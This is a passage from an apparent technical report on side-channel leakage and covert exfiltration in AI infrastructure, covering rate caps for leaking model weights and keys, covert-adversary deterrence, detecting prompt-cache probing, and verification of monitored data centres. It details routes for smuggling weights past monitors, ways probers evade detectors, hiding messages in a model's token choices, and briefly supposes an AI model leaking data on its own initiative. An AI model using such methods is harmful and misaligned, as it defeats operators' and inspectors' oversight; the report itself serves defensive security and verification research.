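|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.05 seconds | 1 bit every 34 hours |
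| Research idea in 100 words | 2,000 bits | 0.4 seconds | 1 bit every 4.4 hours |
| 4-kilobyte prompt | 32,000 bits | 6 seconds | 1 bit every 16 minutes |
| 70 billion one-byte weights | 560 billion bits | 3.5 years | 18 kilobits per second |

A cap low enough to protect the weights for years would not protect the other three, and protecting the key for even a year would require a cap about two billion times lower.

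Replacing some keys often can limit how much of each one leaks. If an operator changes a 256-bit login key every hour, a cap of 0.03 bits per second would let at most 108 bits leak before the key expired. This method doesn't protect research ideas, because a company can't replace them as it replaces keys.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report based partly on a workshop with 20 experts, examines the theft of new techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. These insights can be extremely valuable. The report cites estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

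The report finds no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal. It gives the example of the attention mechanism behind modern language models, which someone could have revealed in an overheard phone call. Small, important ideas lack what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a natural "size defense". Some insights are much larger, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. But 50,000 lines of 40 characters each total only 2 megabytes, which a channel carrying 5 kilobits per second could leak in less than an hour.

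A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to apply a stolen insight. The thief can, however, reuse that insight in successive generations of models.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information among teams and systems so that fewer people and machines have the whole idea. An inside sender then has less information to leak, so this can help even when a channel is fast enough to carry everything the sender knows. It also addresses leaks through conversation and recruitment, which limits on a machine's traffic would not stop. The experts considered these leaks highly feasible for attackers at every level.

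### Ways around the cap

The 3.5-year estimate for the weights assumes that the thief sends every byte. Engineers often store each weight in four bits with a modest loss of quality, which would halve the time. A thief with enough control of the machines could also train a smaller model to imitate the large one and send that instead. A model with 8 billion four-bit weights would take 74 days to send. If the company had adapted a public model, the thief might need to send only the changes. An add-on of 100 million one-byte weights, for example, would take less than two days.

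An attacker can also copy a model's abilities by stealing its answers instead of its weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers a distillation attack, in which a rival trains a model on Claude's answers, successful if it involves about 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in high-risk abilities. If each transcript had 5,000 tokens, leaking them all at 5 kilobits per second would take about two days, even without compression. The resulting model would probably be weaker than the original, but a cap based on the size of the weights would not account for this kind of theft.

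Capping each channel separately is not enough, because the capacities of parallel channels add up. If 1,000 servers each leaked a different part of the weights at 5 kilobits per second, the whole model would be out in 31 hours. The cap therefore has to apply to the total leaving the protected area. MIRI's list of possible routes includes radio waves, hidden optical fibre, power cables, and sound in air, metal and cooling water. MIRI presents the list as comprehensive but calls that a strong claim and invites criticism. The underlying research took three weeks. If the list misses a channel, the real total could be much higher than the calculated one.

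A patient attacker can also keep sending for as long as the channel stays open, so a rate limit protects a secret only if the amount that can leak while the secret is still valuable is well below what the thief needs. A limit may protect model weights, because newer models will probably have overtaken a model that takes 3.5 years to steal. A long transfer also gives the defender more opportunities to notice it. If each day carried an independent 1 per cent chance of detection, the thief would have about two chances in a million of finishing unnoticed. Neither advantage applies if the thief needs only the key, which would take a twentieth of a second to send.

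## When the threat of detection can replace prevention

An attacker who fears exposure may choose not to exploit an open side channel. Cryptographers have worked out how likely detection must be to deter such an attacker, and what a system must do to guarantee that likelihood.

### Covert adversaries

Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied participants who don't trust one another but want to compute something together. Two hospitals, for example, might want to count the patients they share without showing each other their records. A good protocol computes the count correctly, reveals nothing else, and stops either hospital from basing its input on the other's.

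Before Aumann and Lindell first presented this work in 2007, protocol designers usually assumed one of two kinds of attacker. A semi-honest attacker follows the protocol but tries to learn more than they should from the messages. A malicious attacker may do anything. Protocols against semi-honest attackers were fast but too weak for many uses. Protocols against malicious attackers existed for any computation, but few were efficient enough to run. One of the best general protocols needed a number of slow public-key operations proportional to the size of the computation. In another, the amount of data grew with a security parameter that had to be at least 680, or perhaps 160 if a conjecture held.

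A covert adversary is willing to cheat unless the risk of exposure is too high. Aumann and Lindell thought this described many businesses and governments. In their definition, a protocol has deterrence factor ε if the honest participants detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε. More exactly, if a strategy can succeed in cheating with probability *p*, the honest participants must catch the cheater with a probability of at least ε × *p*. The definition includes *p* because an attacker who cheats in only one session in 100 cannot be caught in half of all sessions.

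Their protocol relies on spot checks. One participant prepares several encrypted copies of the computation. The other chooses one at random to use and has the rest opened for inspection. With three copies, a cheater who corrupts one of them escapes only if the other participant happens to choose that copy, which is a one-in-three chance. The protocol also splits each input bit into random shares, so that the cheater can't learn a bit by making the computation fail for only one of its values. With ℓ copies and *m* shares for each bit,

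ε = (1 − 1/ℓ) × (1 − 2^(1−m))

Three copies and three shares give a deterrence factor of 1/2, and ten of each give about 0.9. At 1/2, the protocol is only a constant factor slower than the semi-honest version.

When ε is 1/2, an attacker who doesn't mind being caught may steal the other side's input half of the time, whereas a protocol secure against malicious attackers would protect it every time. In weaker versions of the definition, the attacker can learn the input even when the attempt is detected, which Aumann and Lindell compare to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. In the strictest version, which their protocol meets, an attacker who is caught learns nothing.

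The definition also requires that the protocol have only a negligible chance of accusing an honest participant, and that all the honest participants name the same culprit. Otherwise a real cheater could blame a fault in the protocol. Cheaters might also blame a computer crash. Aumann and Lindell reply that an honest participant can save everything to disk before sending each message and resume after a restart, so a crash that destroys the records would look suspicious.

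### Proof and penalties

In basic covert security, the victim knows who cheated but can't prove it, because the victim could have forged the record of the session. This matters most when the cheater is powerful, such as a large company dealing with a private citizen. *Calling out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) described a protocol that gives the victim a certificate of the cheating. Anyone can check the certificate without learning the victim's data, and nobody can forge one to frame an honest participant.

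The protocol makes each participant supply signed answers to all the possible checks without knowing which answer the other side will open, so a cheater must take the risk before finding out whether they will be caught. Signing every message would not be enough by itself, because a cheater could stop replying whenever the next signed message would be incriminating.

Public proof of cheating damages a reputation only if the cheater can't easily take a new name. *Financially Backed Covert Security*, by Faust, Hazay and colleagues, addresses this problem by requiring every participant to pay a deposit in advance. If someone proves that a participant cheated, a judge destroys that participant's deposit. The judge can be a program on a blockchain, and it needs to recalculate only one disputed message instead of the whole session.

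### How likely detection must be

Suppose an attacker gains *G* by cheating undetected, loses *L* if the other side detects it, and gets nothing by behaving honestly. Cheating is then worth on average

(1 − ε)G − εL

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when

ε > G / (G + L)

The result is a special case of a condition that Asharov and Orlandi give for an attacker who also values the honest outcome. The result explains why public proof is useful. Suppose a cheater would lose as much from a private accusation as they hoped to gain by cheating. The chance of detection must then exceed 50 per cent to deter them. If public proof raises the loss to nine times the hoped-for gain, a chance above 10 per cent is enough.

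*L* is the net loss, after counting anything the attacker keeps. That matters for side channels because an attacker who is caught still knows the secret. If the attacker keeps the full gain and pays a fine *F*, then *L* is *F* − *G* and the condition becomes ε > *G*/*F*. A fine smaller than the gain would not deter such an attacker even if detection were certain.

Random inspection can produce the required chance of detection. If a fraction *p* of devices has been altered and an inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

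1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of devices have been altered, checking 300 at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Far fewer checks may be enough to deter tampering.

| Loss compared with gain | Detection must exceed | Checks needed if 1% of devices are altered |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 90% | 230 |
| Equal | 50% | 69 |
| Nine times | 10% | 11 |

These numbers barely depend on the size of the facility, so a larger facility can check a smaller share of its devices. But inspection works poorly if the attacker needs to alter only a few devices. The same 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of finding a problem that affects one device in 1,000, and a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a single altered device among 100,000.

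MIRI notes that the formula holds only if every check of an altered device finds the alteration. If each such check had only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, 300 checks would detect an alteration 26 per cent of the time, and it would take about 3,000 to get back to 95 per cent. Extra checks don't help if the inspectors' methods can't reveal the alteration at all.

A MIRI post describes inspections that range from measuring a machine from the outside to opening it, X-raying its parts and destroying them in a laboratory. The author is unsure whether even destructive inspection favours the inspector or the cheater. The argument that it favours the inspector rests on his or her intuition that intelligence services would know what to look for.

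A detector can deter attackers only if they know about it, but publishing its exact detection limits helps them stay below those limits. MIRI suggests announcing that sensors exceed a certain sensitivity without saying by how much.

### Which attackers it can deter

The threat of detection can replace prevention only under four conditions:

- Exploiting the channel leaves evidence.
- The evidence identifies somebody.
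- That person or organisation then suffers a penalty large enough to matter.
- The defender can tolerate the harm done before detection.

The three kinds of attacker meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | Passive observer | Active prober | Inside sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | None in the service's records | Requests in the provider's logs | Unusual signals or altered equipment, if anyone looks |
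| Identity | Unknown | An account, but perhaps not a person | Often the operator, less often one employee |
| Penalty | None | Loss of the account, or more if the provider knows the customer | Loss of a job, contract or deposit, or prosecution |
| Harm before detection | Unlimited | One answer may be enough | Small for model weights, total for a key |

A passive observer does not meet the first condition. Aumann and Lindell's definition of covert security requires full protection against such an attacker, because a participant who follows every rule and only studies the messages gives nobody grounds for an accusation.

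The active prober leaves evidence, but that evidence may look innocent. Sun and Xiao point out that some honest customers send batches of long documents and ask for one token about each, for instance to classify it. A prober can imitate such a batch and hide the probe in it. If the provider's rules use timing, lengths and account details but not cache hits, they must block the imitator and the honest customers at the same rate. A reading on a busy machine takes between 20 and 176 requests, depending on the length of the secret text, and one reading can be enough. The prober can also spread the requests across accounts that the provider cannot link.

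Penalties will probably deter a known business customer more than someone who can open a new account in minutes. Requiring a deposit would help, but it would have to exceed the value of the secret, which the provider usually doesn't know. The provider would also need a detector that can distinguish probing from ordinary use.

The threat of detection is most promising against an insider who leaks data, especially when the suspect is the organisation that runs the machines. *CrudiTEE* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a cryptocurrency wallet designed around this idea. The wallet keeps customers' signing keys inside trusted execution environments, but its designers assume that the operator could extract them through side channels. The operator therefore puts down collateral. If a customer disputes a signature and the operator can't show that the customer authorised it, a program on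 a blockchain automatically compensates the customer.

The collateral works because a thief has to use a stolen key to profit from it, and that use leaves a public signature. It doesn't reveal the side-channel attack itself. Profiting from a stolen prompt or research idea requires no such public act. An operator who reads a customer's contract can act on it privately, and the customer may never find out.

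Outsiders have no collateral to lose, so Zhou and colleagues propose paying them to stop early. The operator splits each key into shares held on several machines, and an attacker who proves they have stolen one share can claim a bounty. For example, if a key has three shares that each cost $0.80 to steal and sell for $1, stealing and selling all three earns the attacker $0.60. Stealing one and claiming a flat bounty of $1.41 earns $0.61, so the attacker does better by reporting the breach, and the operator can replace the key before anyone has all of it. A bounty of $1.01 per share would not work, because the attacker would earn more by stealing all three before claiming it.

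The calculation is harder in practice because the operator must estimate the attacker's costs and chances of success. The scheme also requires a secret that can be divided and replaced, so it cannot protect prompts.

### Is a covert adversary cheaper to stop?

MIRI argues that defending against covert adversaries can take significantly fewer resources than defending against attackers who don't care about exposure. A traditional defender may lose everything through one mistake. But a covert adversary loses if it is caught once, so the defender can keep adding ways to detect cheating until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

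The argument is well founded for cryptographic protocols, where Aumann and Lindell proved both the deterrence factor and the gain in efficiency. But their proofs cover only the messages that participants exchange, not heat, radio waves or timing. MIRI applies the idea to monitored data centres, but its low estimate of what such a facility would cost also depends on tolerating some leakage, so the estimate doesn't show how much the assumption about the attacker saves by itself.

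Adding detectors helps most when they fail independently. Three independent detectors that each catch half of all attempts would together catch 87.5 per cent. But an attacker who can buy the same equipment can practise on a copy and attack only after finding a method that evades all three. Ordinary tests would then overestimate the chance of detection.

False alarms are a more serious problem. Suppose an inspection wrongly flags 1 per cent of unaltered devices. In an honest facility, 300 checks would produce three flags on average, compared with about six if 1 per cent of the devices had been altered. An honest facility would get six or more flags about 8 per cent of the time, so a cheater could plausibly blame the detector.

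If the inspectors get used to dismissing flags, the deterrent weakens further. A 95 per cent chance of detection and a 10 per cent chance that anyone acts on it give a 9.5 per cent chance of a penalty. That is too low to deter even an attacker whose potential loss is nine times the gain.

Punishing every flag also weakens the incentive to behave. If an honest participant faces a probability φ of wrongly suffering the same loss *L*, honesty is worth −φ*L* instead of zero, and the condition becomes

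ε > (G + φL) / (G + L)

When the loss is nine times the gain, a 5 per cent chance of false accusation raises the required chance of detection from 10 to 14.5 per cent. It may also lead an innocent operator to refuse to take part.

How much this objection matters depends on the kind of check. An AI model that reads logs and judges whether someone used a system for a forbidden purpose will make mistakes that people can argue about. Repeating a recorded calculation and comparing the results bit by bit leaves much less room for argument, if the calculation always gives exactly the same result. Even then, a mismatch may come from faulty hardware, so both sides need to agree beforehand on how to investigate one and who decides the cause.

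Some cheating produces output that an honest participant could also have produced. Aumann and Lindell give the example of a participant who should send a random bit but always sends 1. An honest participant would also send 1 half of the time, so a single session can't prove cheating. An inside sender could similarly hide data in choices that are supposed to be random. The defender then has to remove those choices or control the randomness, because monitoring the choices won't produce proof.

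A thief who takes an encryption key in one step faces only one chance of detection, unlike someone who needs years to copy a model's weights. If the thief would lose nine times as much by being caught as they would gain by succeeding, the probability of detection must be above 10 per cent to deter them. Detection may still come too late to limit the damage.

For some attackers, no realistic penalty is large enough. If an attacker would gain 99 times as much from success as it would lose from being caught, the chance of detection must exceed 99 per cent to deter it, which is close to requiring prevention. A government that expects stolen model weights to give it a decisive advantage might accept the risk of being caught, as might an employee who plans to leave the country. Punishment cannot deter a planted program, and its author may be impossible to identify. Deterrence would also fail against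 an AI model that leaked data on its own initiative if the prospect of later consequences did not affect its behaviour.

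## Detecting exploitation in a running AI service

A passive observer of encrypted traffic leaves nothing in the provider's logs during the attack, but many of these attacks first require training data collected by querying the model. Whisper Leak used about 10,000 requests on one topic for each model. A provider might notice an account sending these requests, but it would look much like one benchmarking the model, and nothing in the logs would connect it to a victim.

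An active prober leaves far more evidence. The provider has the text, time, length, settings and billing record of every request, and knows which account sent it. If the serving software records who created each piece of cached text, the provider also knows which requests reused text cached for another customer. It is still difficult to distinguish a prober's requests from those of other customers.

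### What probing looks like

The number of requests a prober needs depends on what they want to know. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026), which proposed KVGov, gives the example of a bank whose software asks for an account's transactions in fixed wording. Guessing 16 tokens of free text could take about 10⁸³ attempts, and guessing an unknown eight-digit account number could take 100 million. Checking whether one particular account number is in the cache takes a single request.

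Sun and Xiao list the requests that published attacks need, for attacks such as SpliceLeak, which targets systems that add documents to prompts, and InputSnatch, which fills in the fields of a known template.

| Attack | What the prober wants | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| EarlyBird | Unknown text | About 113 per token |
| SpliceLeak | Unknown text | As few as 63 per token |
| InputSnatch | Unknown fields in a known template | 300 to 600 practice runs, then guesses for each field |
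| Sun and Xiao | Whether a known text is in the cache | 4 on an idle machine, 20 to 176 on a busy one |

At 113 requests per token, recovering a 20-token sentence takes about 2,260 requests, many of which begin with the same text. Even testing for a known text produces a recognisable pattern. To read a 1,024-token text on a machine running at half capacity, Sun and Xiao's method sends 51 requests within about 76 ms, each asking for one token of output.

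A provider could therefore look for bursts of requests. Enforcing its per-minute limits second by second would block this burst from any account allowed fewer than about 3,000 requests a minute, but the attacker could split the burst among several accounts. Spacing out all customers' requests is harder to evade. On a busy machine, admitting one request every 5 ms cut the attacker's advantage on 1,024-token texts to between 0.56 and 0.66. On an idle machine with a different processor, the attack still worked perfectly with gaps of up to 30 ms.

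Very short outputs are a weaker sign of exploitation, because honest customers who use a model to classify documents also need only one token per document.

### Counting guesses

Mirage, Yan and Zhang's defense for shared caches, counts guesses by keeping a score for each customer and each sensitive opening:

new score = old score × 0.995^(seconds since the last request) + 1 if the continuation is new

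Mirage delays the replies when the score exceeds 1. Wrong guesses raise the score as much as right ones, but exact repeats don't raise it. The scores are stored outside the graphics processor, so a prober can't erase them by flushing the cache.

Yan and Zhang's simulation with separate scores for each customer delayed no innocent requests, but that doesn't establish the false-alarm rate. Under the published rule, a doctor who asks two different questions about one patient's record looks like a prober, and so does anyone who sends a follow-up message in the same conversation. The old score never quite decays to zero, so with a limit of exactly 1, the second question would trigger a delay however long the doctor waited, unless the software rounds small scores down. This is tolerable only because a false alarm delays the doctor by about a quarter of a second, and the rule would be unusable if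 every alarm suspended an account.

Yan and Zhang tested Mirage against an attacker who knew its design and spread guesses out over time. That attacker picked the right candidate 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.5 per cent by chance. The test made three assumptions that favoured the attacker: the score returned to zero before each guess, the victim's text stayed in the cache, and the attacker's own guesses left nothing there. Counting exact repeats as well cut the figure to 25.5 per cent. In a more realistic test with eight candidates, the attacker did no better than chance. Yan and Zhang treat 76.5 per cent as an upper bound, although long cache retention would make it more realistic to assume that the victim's text stays cached.

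A version of the method for semantic caches, which store finished answers and reuse them for similar questions, counts how many different topics someone asks about in quick succession. In a test with ten candidate medical topics, it cut the attacker's success rate from 96–99 per cent to 4–13 per cent, where random guessing would achieve 10 per cent, and it delayed no innocent requests. But it reacts only after several topics, so an attacker who asks about just one would probably not trigger it.

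CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, puts a marker called "AttackFlag" on text that a second customer has reused. The flag is poor evidence of an attack, because innocent customers' prompts often begin with the same text.

A prober may also try to manipulate the detector. Pennas and colleagues note that someone could flood the service with requests until cache hits and misses took about the same time, which would make CacheSolidarity switch off its protection. They make this harder by averaging over many recent requests and using a fixed threshold.

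### Imitating an honest customer

Sun and Xiao raise a more basic problem, which is that a prober can hide a test in a batch that looks like one from an honest company sorting documents. If timing, lengths, settings and account details follow the same distribution for probers and honest companies, a rule that ignores the text and the cache hits must block both groups at the same rate. If the imitation is imperfect, the two rates can differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions. With a distance of 0.05, a rule that blocks half of the imitators also blocks at least 45 per cent of the honest companies.

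The argument depends on the prober knowing in detail how such companies behave and having accounts that resemble theirs. If the prober needs several accounts, the provider must be unable to link them. The provider must also have customers like these and want to keep them. Sun and Xiao didn't measure how common these customers are or test a detector against an imitator. On a service where hardly anyone sends 51 one-token requests in 76 ms, the provider could block everyone who does with little effect on legitimate customers.

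Defenders can also make matching accounts harder to get by verifying businesses and checking their payment history. Another option is to give batch customers separate caches, which removes the leak to anyone imitating them. Those customers would no longer benefit from text cached for others, but other customers could still share a cache.

A rule can also examine the text itself. Twenty documents that differ only in a patient's name look suspicious, but one contract among 50 other documents does not.

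Cache hits are more informative, since an honest company sending its own documents should rarely match another customer's. But the provider can't block requests that hit the cache, because a refusal would reveal the hit. It could instead review hits later and act only on a pattern of many, so that its response doesn't confirm any single guess. The prober would already have learned the answers from the timing, so later action can only deter further probing.

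### Watching the processor

Attacks between programs on the same machine leave evidence in the processor's hardware performance counters, which count events such as cache misses to help developers find bugs and slow code. Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe usually raise the number of misses because they keep pushing data out of the cache. A detector reads the counters at regular intervals and looks for patterns that resemble known attacks or differ from normal behaviour.

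Detection results can look excellent. Kosasih (2023), in *A Tale of Unrealized Hope*, built a detector called CacheGuardian-Sentinel that caught all 1,000 attack runs within 300 ms and flagged none of 1,000 runs of ordinary programs. If it caught an attack on a language model as quickly, and the model produced a token every 20 to 50 ms, the attacker would get only 6 to 15 tokens before the alarm.

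*EVAX* (2026) uses a detector to switch on high-overhead protections only when they seem necessary. The paper claims that this reduces the overhead of two such protections to 1.26 and 3.45 per cent, and that the detector can also recognise disguised and previously unknown attacks. As with Mirage, a false alarm slows the system somewhat but does not lead to anyone being accused.

Kosasih built CacheGuardian-Sentinel to show that a perfect score proves little. Kosasih's paper also surveys 48 publications on detecting cache attacks with performance counters. Of the detectors whose code Kosasih obtained, only two worked, one by Payer and one by Depoix and Altmeyer. The last column of the table below shows how much each detector slowed a program on the same processor core.

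| Detector | Attacks missed | False alarms | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | 13.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Depoix and Altmeyer | 15.7% | 50% | 41.7% |
| CacheGuardian-Sentinel | 0% | 0% | 51.7% |

The false-alarm figures come from a small range of software, including a compiler, an encryption program and a stress test. Depoix and Altmeyer's detector raised exactly 500 false alarms in 1,000 runs, which suggests it flagged some programs every time. A server running other software could produce very different results. Kosasih also cites Das and colleagues, who found that variations of 1 to 5 per cent in the counts can make such detectors perform poorly.

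Of the 48 publications, 22 mentioned that an attacker might adapt, but only eight tested any modified attack. Attacks that Kosasih disguised as the activity of ordinary programs stole data and evaded all three detectors.

Some attacks hardly affect the counters. *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017) examines Flush+Flush, which times the removal of data from the cache without reading it back. The attack causes no cache misses and very few cache accesses, so the thesis concludes that detecting it with the available counters is infeasible. The tested hardware could also monitor only four kinds of event at once.

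An attacker can also steal less data at a time to avoid detection. Kosasih reports that Jiang and colleagues attacked programs protected by Intel's SGX and took as little as one bit per run. Existing detectors could catch these attacks only with many false alarms. The method suits stealing an encryption key, which a server uses repeatedly. It would work less well on a user's prompt, which the server may process only once.

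### Planted decoys

A canary is a fake record that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A provider could put records of fictitious customers in its prompt cache and raise an alarm when another account's request matches one. None of the published defenses in Sun and Xiao's comparison uses canaries, so the figures here are calculations rather than test results.

Suppose a prober tries names in random order until they find the victim's, and the cache also holds *c* fictitious names from the same list. The chance that the prober hits a canary first is

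c / (c + 1)

With five canaries, the figure is 83 per cent. Canaries do not detect a prober who already has the right name or document and tests only that.

A name that a prober might guess might also belong to an honest customer, so a match can be accidental. A long random string would avoid accidental matches, but no prober would guess it. A match proves only that an account sent the text, not that anyone timed the reply or that the account's owner sent the request.

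A company can also put a canary, such as a fake password or web address, in its prompts and watch for anyone using it. If someone does, the prompt has leaked, but the leak could just as easily have come from an employee, a stolen log or an infected computer as from a side channel. Using a different canary in each place helps narrow down the source. For example, a canary that existed only in one day's prompts can't have come from an older log.

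Planting a fake password as a canary and watching for its use is one of the few ways to detect a passive observer, but it is unreliable. Traffic analysis is much better at recovering topics and common phrases than random strings, so an observer would rarely recover the whole password. The observer may also never act on what they learn, so an unused canary is weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

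### False alarms on a large service

Suppose a service has one million active accounts a day and 100 of them are probing. A detector that flags 95 per cent of the probers and 0.1 per cent of the honest accounts raises 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day, so roughly one alarm in 12 is correct. If each alarm took ten minutes to review, the work would require 23 people working eight-hour days. If false alarms were distributed randomly, 31 per cent of honest accounts would be flagged at least once in a year.

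The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half the alarms to be correct. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector meets this rate, a tester would need about 31,500 honest examples without a single false alarm. A test on 1,000 examples, like Kosasih's, can show only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent, which could still mean 3,000 false alarms a day on this service.

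A second check that confirmed 95 per cent of the real alarms and only 1 per cent of the false ones would leave about 90 correct alarms and ten false ones. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes. An honest company that sends documents in bursts will probably also ask for short outputs, so both checks would flag it or both would clear it, and a prober imitating it would get the same result.

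Providers can also choose more carefully what to review. Addagada proposes dividing audits among customers according to the value at risk. In a simulation with ten customers, this cut the attacker's expected gain by 12.6 per cent compared with random audits. The improvement is modest, and nobody has tested the method on a real service.

### What detection can cover now

| Attack | Coverage now |
|---|---|
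| Recording encrypted traffic | None, unless the observer uses a canary |
| Recovering an unknown prompt from the cache | Good in tests, if the provider can link the prober's accounts |
| Checking a long list of names | Partial, because honest software also fills one template with many names |
| Checking one known text | Little, because one reading can be enough and may look like ordinary work |
| Standard processor-cache attacks | Good in the laboratory, with unknown false-alarm rates on real servers |
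| Disguised or very slow processor-cache attacks | Little |

Detection is most useful today against attackers who need many attempts and can't easily get new accounts. Even then, the safest automatic response is a mild one, such as a short delay or a separate cache, because most alarms on a large service are likely to be false. A provider that needs to stop someone from checking whether a single known document is in the cache can't rely on detection and should keep its customers' caches separate.

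## Detecting hidden data transfer from a monitored data centre

A future international agreement on AI might ban unregistered models or limit the training of new ones. The operator of a data centre would then have to convince a foreign inspector that its machines do only declared work, without revealing its model weights or its customers' data. In the hardest case, the operator is a government working with its own companies. It can alter any machine it owns but wants to avoid being caught, so it is both an inside sender and a covert adversary.

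Most secret computing is useless to the operator unless the results leave the data centre. One proposal is to record all data entering or leaving it and check later that the declared work explains that data. A cheating operator would then have to hide data in ordinary network traffic, send it by a physical route that bypasses the monitors, or conceal it in the model's answers.

### The Secure Gateway Device

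Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway to sit between an AI data centre and the outside world. It works as follows:

1. **Interception.** Every external link passes through the gateway. It sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts internet traffic, so it can usually read the contents.
2. **Joint randomness.** The operator's and the inspector's devices each choose random numbers and commit to them before revealing them. They combine the two sets bit by bit, so neither side can control the result.
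3. **Rewriting.** A component called an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely. It sets padding to zero and fills other fields with the joint random numbers.
4. **Retiming.** The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
5. **Hashing.** The gateway computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The operator keeps the contents.
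6. **Challenge.** The inspector later picks some hashes at random. The operator must give a secure checking facility the matching data and the inputs that produced it, and the facility reruns the work.

Header fields can carry hidden data. When a data centre opens a connection, it typically picks one of 28,232 port numbers, and that choice can convey nearly 15 bits. The warden replaces the number and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right program. Fixed header values would be easier to check, but predictable sequence numbers could let outsiders hijack connections.

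Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Optical splitters, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check. The operator recomputes every hash to make sure the inspector receives only hashes, and both sides check that the warden used the agreed random numbers.

Storing the records should be affordable. For a data centre with 100,000 processors, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing data would fill at most 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre.

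The gateway doesn't close every channel in the traffic it handles. The table gives the researchers' estimates of what could remain.

| Remaining channel | Possible rate | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10 ms window | About 1.9 kilobits per second on a fast link | Fix the number for each connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Fix the order |
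| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit per day | Monitor failure rates or add fake failures |
| Choice of words in model answers | About 40 megabits per second | Recompute the answers exactly |

The estimate for failures assumes that a cluster of 200,000 processors has about 96 genuine failures a day. If the operator fakes that many and chooses which of 8,000 tokens each answer stops at, each fake failure conveys about 13 bits. Together, a day's fake failures can leak four encryption keys without an unusual failure rate.

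The gateway isn't designed to restrict hidden incoming messages, find undeclared data centres, or check whether declared work is legal. It also can't stop the operator from hiding data in legitimate readings that can't be checked, such as processor temperatures, so the agreement would have to limit those readings.

So far, the researchers have tested only a simulation written in Python, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have used programmable network switches to build active wardens for links that fast. But nobody has yet built one in the kind of fixed circuitry that a treaty would probably require, according to Cankaya's working draft for MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*.

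### Physical routes past the monitors

The gateway is useless if the operator can send data around it. A May 2026 survey by MIRI's Technical Governance Team compiles the data rates that physical channels around it might reach.

| Route | Rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Radio signals from ordinary memory chips | 300 kilobits per second | At very close range |
| The same signals through a wall | 100 kilobits per second | 15 cm of concrete |
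| Ultrasound in air | 800 kilobits per second | At 0.7 m, falling to 180 at 6 m |
| Ultrasound in metal | 17 megabits per second | Through about 6 cm of steel |
| Ultrasound in steel and water | 4 megabits per second | Across a layer of water, not along a pipe |
| Power lines, using only software | 1 kilobit per second | Varying the processor's power use |
| Power lines, with a hidden modem | Several megabits per second | Technology already sold for homes |
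| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kilobits per second | Calculated, not demonstrated |

Many of the experiments covered only a few centimetres or metres, and the ultrasound tests in metal used devices attached to clean, flat surfaces with gel. Sending data out of a working data centre would be harder, but a government could build better equipment. MIRI would address radio and power lines first, because an operator can use them without hiding extra hardware.

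The survey's target is to limit covert communication to a few kilobits per second. Its example design encloses each group of eight server racks in sheet metal. Openings for cables, air and water turn through at least two right angles, which weakens radio waves and sound. Inside, jammers aim noise at the racks, and antennas behind them listen for forbidden signals. These signals can be detected during brief pauses in the jamming or by subtracting the noise, which only the inspector can predict.

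Other measures interrupt the remaining routes. Air gaps and vibration isolation keep sound from travelling between racks, and cooling water falls through the air inside a transparent tank so no continuous column of water can carry a signal. Equipment at the boundary converts light in the optical cables to electricity and back, which removes any signal hidden in the light's colour or polarisation. A glass plate under each rack shatters if anyone drills up from a tunnel. Inspectors also check random samples of the hardware for hidden transmitters.

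Power cables are the hardest part because a filter must let the electricity through. Commercial filters typically let some low frequencies through as well. MIRI calculates that the 64 cables serving one group of racks could carry between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits per second in total, far above the target. Jamming could reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 bits per second each, the 64 cables would still carry 3.2 kilobits per second, a large part of the group's allowance.

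The allowance also adds up across a large facility. A data centre with 100,000 processors, at 72 per rack, has about 174 groups of eight racks. If each group leaked 5 kilobits per second and all the signals got out of the building, the total would be 870 kilobits per second. At that rate, a 70-gigabyte model would take about a week to leak, compared with 3.5 years for a single group.

MIRI estimates that parts for the defenses would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. The estimate comes from a three-week study that its author calls a work in progress, not from a working system. It assumes mass production and leaves out the cost of guards and inspections.

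Inspections could cost more than the equipment. Destroying ten racks to look for hidden devices would cost $40 million at the survey's price of $4 million per rack, while parts for all 174 groups would cost between $6 million and $26 million.

### Messages hidden in model answers

Even if the physical defenses worked perfectly, the operator could hide data in the answers that the centre sends to customers. A language model assigns a probability to every next token, and the serving software normally uses random numbers to choose one. If "big" and "large" are equally likely, the operator can instead choose "big" to send a zero and "large" to send a one. If the operator encrypts the message first, the choices look random, so nobody can find the message by reading the text.

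An inspector can remove most of this freedom by requiring the operator to record the seed, the starting value that determines the random numbers. In one common method, the software chooses the token *i* with the highest value of

ℓᵢ / T + gᵢ

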